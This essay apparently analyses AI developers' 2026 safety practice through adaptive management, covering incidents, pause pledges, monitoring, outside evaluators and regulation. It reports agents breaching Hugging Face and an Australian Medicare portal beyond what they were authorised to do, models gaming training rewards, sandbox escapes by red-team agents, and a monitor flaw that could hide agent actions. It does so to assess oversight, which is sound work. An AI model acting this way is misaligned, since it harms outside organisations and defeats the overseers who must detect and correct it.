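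OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's response or its planned remedies. They say the company shared a great deal of material and, except where their report notes otherwise, withheld nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong still objected to the restrictions and wanted AI investigators to have the access and independence of air crash investigators.

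Learning from an incident requires knowing its causes as well as the sequence of events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for such investigations to establish which training runs had encouraged the misconduct, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A developer that resumes work sooner may be testing a fix before anyone knows whether it addresses the right fault.

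### The Medicare portal and other breaches

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one institution, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public information.

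Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing billions of past runs by models in training. The company waited 30 days before emailing an address that the agency used for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

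83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email, and officials took several more days to respond. By then the attack was over, and although the agency could repair the portal, nobody could make the copied information private again. The government believes that the agent did not reach personal data, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

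OpenAI has since shortened the delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models live during testing and receives an alarm when they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, and a working adaptive cycle should produce this kind of improvement. But the agents needed less than 48 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI may have received the alarm long before it sent the notice, and the speed of the alarm matters more for stopping an attack.

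A government review of the Medicare case ended in November. The government accepted all the recommendations but did not publish the findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents. Outsiders therefore still know more about when people sent messages than about why the agent broke in or why OpenAI's controls failed.

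On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its models had also breached outside organisations, three of them, during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so the earliest case may have gone unreported for about three months. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, later told the Australian committee that after the Hugging Face breach the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. OpenAI has also reported that a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator gave its models access to the public internet.

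These cases suggest a weakness in how models are tested across the industry, not only at one company. To find out what a model can do, evaluators remove some of its safeguards and give it a difficult task, so they must rely on the test environment to contain it. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, the company had a suitable control but was not using it where the risk was greatest.

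### Caught early, or only survivable?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and there is a reasonable case for optimism about it. Nobody is known to have been seriously hurt in any of these breaches, developers learned from them, and OpenAI appears to have become faster at reporting. The agents also misbehaved fairly openly. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but still took part. Yudkowsky compares them to borrowers who stole too early, which gives developers a chance to correct them before failures become more serious.

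On a pessimistic reading, we should expect published cases to show only recoverable failures, because a failure that disempowered humanity, as in a failed first critical try, would leave nobody to report it. The record would look the same whether developers are good at containing dangerous systems or have not yet run one that could do irrecoverable harm.

The small number of cases adds to the difficulty. The GPT-4o update, the long-running model, the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's disclosure give us five failures, all recoverable. If we treat them as independent and assume that an unrecoverable failure would also have appeared in the record, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 45 per cent of such failures are unrecoverable. Allowing for the missing reports would weaken that conclusion further.

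Less dramatic failures may be missing too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes one that OpenAI had not disclosed. Outside researchers reported in September that the company's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German website for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify the victims of such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Any count of incidents therefore depends partly on what companies look for and choose to report.

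Time to detection is better evidence of a developer's control than the size of the harm, because harm can stay small even when control is poor. A developer with good control would have noticed within hours that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI took nine days, after acting too weakly on earlier warnings, and took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. The agents' goals, a passing score or some medical statistics, limited the damage at least as much as anyone's intervention did. Equally skilled agents with a more destructive goal would have had just as long to act before OpenAI noticed.

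The optimistic reading is therefore right about learning. Developers found real faults before those faults caused a catastrophe, and the repairs may help with the next system. But the record gives little reason to think that developers would have contained a more dangerous system in time.

Keeping a system inside the company therefore does not by itself make a capability step reversible. OpenAI could lock away the model's weights once it knew what had happened, but the harm came from running the model. Control has to work faster than the system can act, during training and testing as well as in the finished product. OpenAI sensibly plans stricter isolation, less internet access and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning, but nobody can yet judge from incidents how well these changes would hold against a much more capable model.

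### Releasing weights

A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but once it releases the weights, everyone who downloads them has their own copy. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) explains that people can run these copies on their own machines, although each model's licence still sets conditions. A hosting site can remove its own copy and the developer can publish a safer version, but neither can make anyone install it. The people who most want the dangerous version are the least likely to replace it. If a million people had downloaded a model and 99 per cent deleted it on request, 10,000 copies would remain, and anyone with one could distribute the model again.

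The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the same point. It adds that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, and that misuse is harder to prevent or trace because people can run the models where nobody is monitoring them. Releasing weights therefore weakens controllability and monitoring as well as reversibility. After release, a developer may not learn that its model has done harm. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect.

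Open weights also have some benefits because they are hard to withdraw. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with closed models, the models' safety restrictions blocked the work because the material looked like an attack. ETN reports that the company tried several closed models before turning to an open one that it could adapt and run on its own systems. No supplier could refuse the request or withdraw the model partway through. Wolf acknowledges that the same qualities can help attackers.

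Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, defends open models as part of the response to AI risk and puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. His company's business depends on sharing models, and his estimate is a personal judgement. But if he is right that the risk is so low, irreversibility matters less.

Open models also limit how long a closed developer can control a dangerous ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A developer may be able to withdraw a closed model that has a dangerous ability, but others could soon have the same ability in an open model, which nobody can withdraw. OpenAI's 83-day delay over Medicare would use up about two-thirds of a four-month lead. The estimate is a rough guide because it measures general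 capability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill may differ. Open models may also trail unreleased models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach, by longer than they trail public ones. Even so, OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

The lag can be useful if defenders learn from closed models before open ones catch up. A developer could also host a model for several months before publishing its weights, a reversible substitute of the kind Walters recommended. Hosted use would reveal some faults while the developer could still fix them. It would reveal less about what people could do after retraining the model or removing its safeguards, so the developer would also have to test modified copies. Australia's planned rules include mandatory evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad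 umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Such an evaluation can prevent the most harm if it happens before release.

A developer can learn from one weight release when deciding on the next, as with dam removals. But it cannot manage the released model adaptively, because nothing it does later can reach every copy. Weight release is therefore acceptable only when the worst plausible use is tolerable from the start, or when the release adds little to what people can already do. A model no more capable than several open ones already in circulation may meet the second condition, but the first open model with a seriously dangerous new ability would meet neither.

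## Rules, pledges and pauses

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that an evaluation had gone wrong but let it continue. Adaptive managers guard against this by deciding in advance how they will respond to bad results. The company that farms salmon at Waitata, for instance, must cut its feed if the seabed becomes too enriched. AI developers have published broadly similar rules since 2023, and in 2026 they had several occasions to follow them, change them or act without them.

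### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI safety levels", each with its own safeguards. As quoted by PC Gamer, this system required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. This is a trigger in the ecologists' sense because it sets both a condition and an action in advance.

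The pledge had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of protection for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many users getting access to an unguarded model, which theft by an employee would hardly affect. That reasoning may be sound, but the change and its timing are also what one would expect from a company trying to make its own standard easier to meet.

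The thresholds also became harder to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier commitment, to keep risk at an acceptable level or stop, is now among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

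Semafor reported a blunter explanation from an executive, who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI call the change the policy's most significant update yet and describe the earlier version as a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. One critic recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

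In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
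| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

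Anthropic has also changed its definition of a highly capable model. In February, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised this in April and again in July. The July revision made clear that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and has found this difficult to operationalize. Structural uncertainty makes a good trigger hard to write because nobody knows which measurement would indicate the danger.

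Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At least 200 employees see each report in full. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company has followed its procedures. These measures make it harder to keep bad news quiet, but the company still decides how to respond to it.

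### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic stopped or reversed work several times in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes none of these steps to a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. The first came in February, during reinforcement learning on the company's model Mythos Preview. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a version of the model saved three days earlier and changed the tasks.

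By spring, flawed training tasks were appearing faster than Anthropic's staff could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty, and readmitted those only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set criteria that teams had to meet before returning.

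After it emerged in July that its models had breached outside organisations, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During that time, it built a monitor that can block a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the model carries it out. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained off until staff could review them by hand.

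Anthropic then tested its explanation. It suspected that rewarding models for cheating in training makes them more willing to do harm in pursuit of a task, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is active adaptive management on a small scale, because it tested a stated hypothesis against a control. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. A pause could not have prevented this, because the warnings never reached anyone who would have called one.

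### OpenAI's Critical threshold

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's main rules, which set two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes and needs safeguards during development too. The framework concentrates on harms that are, among other things, instantaneous or impossible to remedy, which is close to the condition of reversibility. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

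On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. The company slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this was the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. According to a White House official, OpenAI informed the administration voluntarily.

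On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the strongest cyber functions and prepared a version with stronger safeguards for the public. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Internally, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved versions, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. The release to selected customers began on 3 September.

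This case comes closer than any other in 2026 to a trigger that worked. OpenAI had published the threshold sixteen months earlier, and it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But crossing the threshold required the company to add sufficient safeguards, not to stop, and OpenAI itself decided what was sufficient. The release began only 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during that time.

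### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's first pause came after the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many tasks involving Astra also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after raising its safety and security requirements.

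Twenty-three days later, on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that work resumed on 1 October. The public learned this on 23 October, about three weeks later.

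OpenAI tested its repairs more severely in September than in early July, when agents got around its fixes within a day. It set teams of AI agents to break out of the new environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated when they should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before training resumed. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out more difficult routes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the resulting set-up as offline. The pause also produced knowledge that helped people outside the company, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

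Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

| Case in 2026 | Trigger | Set beforehand? | Action | Duration | Who verified it |
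|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training tasks outpacing repairs | No published threshold | Froze changes to training environments | About a month | Anthropic staff |
| Anthropic, July–August | Breaches during evaluations | No published threshold | Paused cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks; some training still off on 31 August | Anthropic; it planned an independent review with METR |
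| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face breach | No published threshold | Paused training of models intended for release; held back the largest run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August–September | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber ability | Yes, in April 2025 | Tightened internal controls; limited the release | From 7 August; limits continued after release | OpenAI |
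| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape | A rule for stopping the suspicious activity, none published for a general pause | Paused training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI, with AI agents as attackers |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within authorised scope | General safety standards, no published figure | Shelved the release | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI |

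### Commitment or discretion?

On a favourable reading, both companies gave up time and money when they found a problem, and the practice is spreading from releases to training. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes this view. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. On this view, the missing triggers matter less than they seem to, because a company can't write a rule for every fault in advance. The duck managers also rebuilt their models in response to an error that their original set-up had not provided for.

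The unfavourable reading is that a company which decides case by case when to stop, for how long and on what evidence to resume has given up none of its discretion. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes the norm as fragile and without a referee. Anthropic's history supports this worry, since the company dropped its firmest promise for competitive reasons before any competitor had tested that promise.

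A pause after a public scandal does little to distinguish between these readings. A committed company would pause after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and so would a company that cared only about regulators, customers and the press. Acting on bad news that outsiders do not have is more informative. Anthropic did this with its rollback in February and its freeze in April, and OpenAI did it when it slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1. These four cases favour commitment. However, they are known only because the companies chose to publish them or because they reached the press, and nobody knows how often staff received similar news and carried on, as happened at OpenAI in June.

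How much a developer gives up by acting also matters. OpenAI's general pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and two weeks is roughly an eighth of the four months by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. A company can pause that long without losing its position. Under Anthropic's original pledge, a pause would have lasted until adequate safeguards existed, which might have taken years. Shelving a finished model was more expensive, though OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. The 2026 record supports the claim that these two developers will stop briefly to fix a problem they know how to fix. It contains no case of a developer giving up its lead because it did not know how to make the next system safe, which is the case that matters most for a capability step.

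### Who checks

Every restart in the table depended on the company's own judgement, though OpenAI let outsiders examine its monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. They assessed the system as of 21 July or earlier, so their review does not show whether the monitoring was adequate when the restarts took place on 28 August and 1 October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers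 were not free to disclose the redactions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings and explain how redactions affect them, but it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

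Even on these terms, outside review is better than self-certification. Apollo plans to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether the monitors would notice, which directly addresses the worry that a system may behave well only when watched. But its team has no announced power to delay a restart, whereas the salmon company at Waitata could not begin without the local council's approval.

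### What the law can require

The European Union has the strongest of the legal powers considered here. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

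These powers fit a deployment change well, because a company can withdraw a hosted model from European customers. A recall would do little about copies of released weights. The Act applies less clearly to a capability step. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but its duties on the most powerful models may extend to how a company develops a model it intends to sell. In December 2026 the Commission had held the powers for four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

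The main duties in New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. By comparison, OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 30 days after finding it, though a breach of that kind might not meet the law's definition of an incident. Faster reports would help other developers learn from an incident before they repeat it. Like the EU's Act, the New York law specifies no capability at which a developer must stop training.

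Illinois has turned to audits. An auditor with enough access could establish whether a company did what its safety plan promised, a check that the August and September restarts lacked. But a compliance audit can only hold a company to what its plan says, and Anthropic's plan no longer contains an unconditional promise to stop. Strict audits also give companies a reason to promise less in their plans.

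President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its November agreements with the four evaluators as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have had some practical effect by December. But no court can enforce it, and a company that found compliance too expensive could leave without penalty.

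In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI. They want regulators to gather evidence and revise rules routinely, though they concede that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability. Their example is the EU, which announced that it would revise the AI Act before all of it had come into force. Commentators attributed this more to American pressure than to new evidence, and a rule that changes because of lobbying rather than monitoring is flexible but not adaptive. The amendment that followed in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

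### Control across the field

A single AI developer is in much the same position as the agency in the Interior Department's example, which manages a small plot surrounded by private land, but only for some risks. When a developer's own model does harm directly, the developer's actions largely determine the outcome, if it notices the harm in time. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could shut them down without anyone else's consent.

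The position is worse for the total risk from all developers. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 23 per cent. If one company makes its systems perfectly safe, this falls only to about 19 per cent. A pause by that company might raise the total if users and researchers moved to a less careful competitor. Anthropic makes this argument for version 3.0. It is reasonable, but it suits any company that wants to continue, and each of the five could make it about the other four.

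A developer has logs of what its own models did, so it can often learn from its own conduct even when it can't control the overall result. In this respect developers are better placed than the agency, which may struggle to distinguish the effects of its own actions from those of its neighbours' actions.

A national government could set one framework for all domestic developers, as the Fish and Wildlife Service does for hunters. This would remove much of the worry about domestic rivals, but an American law would not bind DeepSeek in China, and neither country has a reason to accept a long pause that the other can ignore. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. These may help each country learn from the other's failures, but they do not limit what either can build. The duck programme had a milder version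 of this problem with Canada, because Canada could not gain a decisive advantage from a larger harvest.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines what happens when prevention fails and several parties have to respond together. Mengesha finds that developers' policies deal mainly with their own models and contain little about failures that spread, such as a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's biological safeguards. No company, regulator or cloud provider controls the whole response, and each would be learning the others' intentions during the emergency. He attributes the neglect to incentives, because the burden of slowing down or keeping emergency capacity in reserve falls on the company that does it, while everyone shares the benefit.

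Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. When the players do not know the threshold for disaster, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers do not know the threshold either, so reducing the scientific uncertainty would also help with control, because companies could more easily agree on a limit they all recognised.

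He proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. To make its plan more of a commitment, a company might have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its declared trigger was met.

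The registry would also supply good evidence about what competitors have built or how well they control it. Both of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on such evidence, and Anthropic expects to lack it often. If companies filed comparable plans and outsiders checked them, a developer could credibly make its promise to stop conditional on the others' promises. Mengesha thinks transparency alone might improve coordination substantially. That seems more likely for emergencies, in which everyone wants the damage to end, than for a long pause, which each company would gain by joining last. The registry would do little about a first failure that nobody survives or can correct, and Mengesha does not offer it as a substitute for prevention.

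### Triggers, monitoring, flexibility and stability

OpenAI's August rules include the most precise trigger that either company has described. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern. The two limits together allow about an hour, compared with the nearly 13 hours that agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems. The rule rightly requires a pause when the teams are in doubt. However, it covers only what the monitors can detect, and it stops a particular activity rather than the development of a whole model.

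A trigger for a capability step would have to specify a finding that stops the next system from being trained or run. OpenAI has moved partway towards this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as a goal, and OpenAI was still writing the framework. By November the company required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review these decisions. This process can stop a model from advancing, but OpenAI has not published what result would do so.

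Monitoring is better supported than it was in most of the river and coastal programmes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which goes well beyond having a formal policy. But natural resource agencies often began monitoring and then lost the budget for it, and OpenAI's new system was only a few months old in December 2026. Mengesha warns that without continued investment, live indicators become occasional check-ins. A company that had gone a year without an incident would be tempted to save computing power by cutting back on monitoring.

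Staff turnover is another weakness. Walters found that successful experiments usually depended on a few dedicated people. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left. Their successors may be as capable, but they did not make the earlier promises.

Both companies have plenty of flexibility. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its scaling policy, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes gave outsiders more power, such as the trust's right to demand a review, while others clarified a definition or relaxed a requirement. Adaptive management allows such revisions in its outer loop, but the duck managers ran the inner loop for years between major revisions. If a threshold changes every few weeks, nobody has time to learn whether it was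 a good one.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard risk management process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later judges the evidence against them, an order that guards against revising the criteria for convenience. They find that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from such frameworks. A developer could follow this order and keep most of its flexibility if it could tighten a threshold at any time but loosen one only for models whose training had not yet begun. A company that learned its threshold was too strict could then correct it for the next model, while the model already approaching the threshold would still have to meet it.
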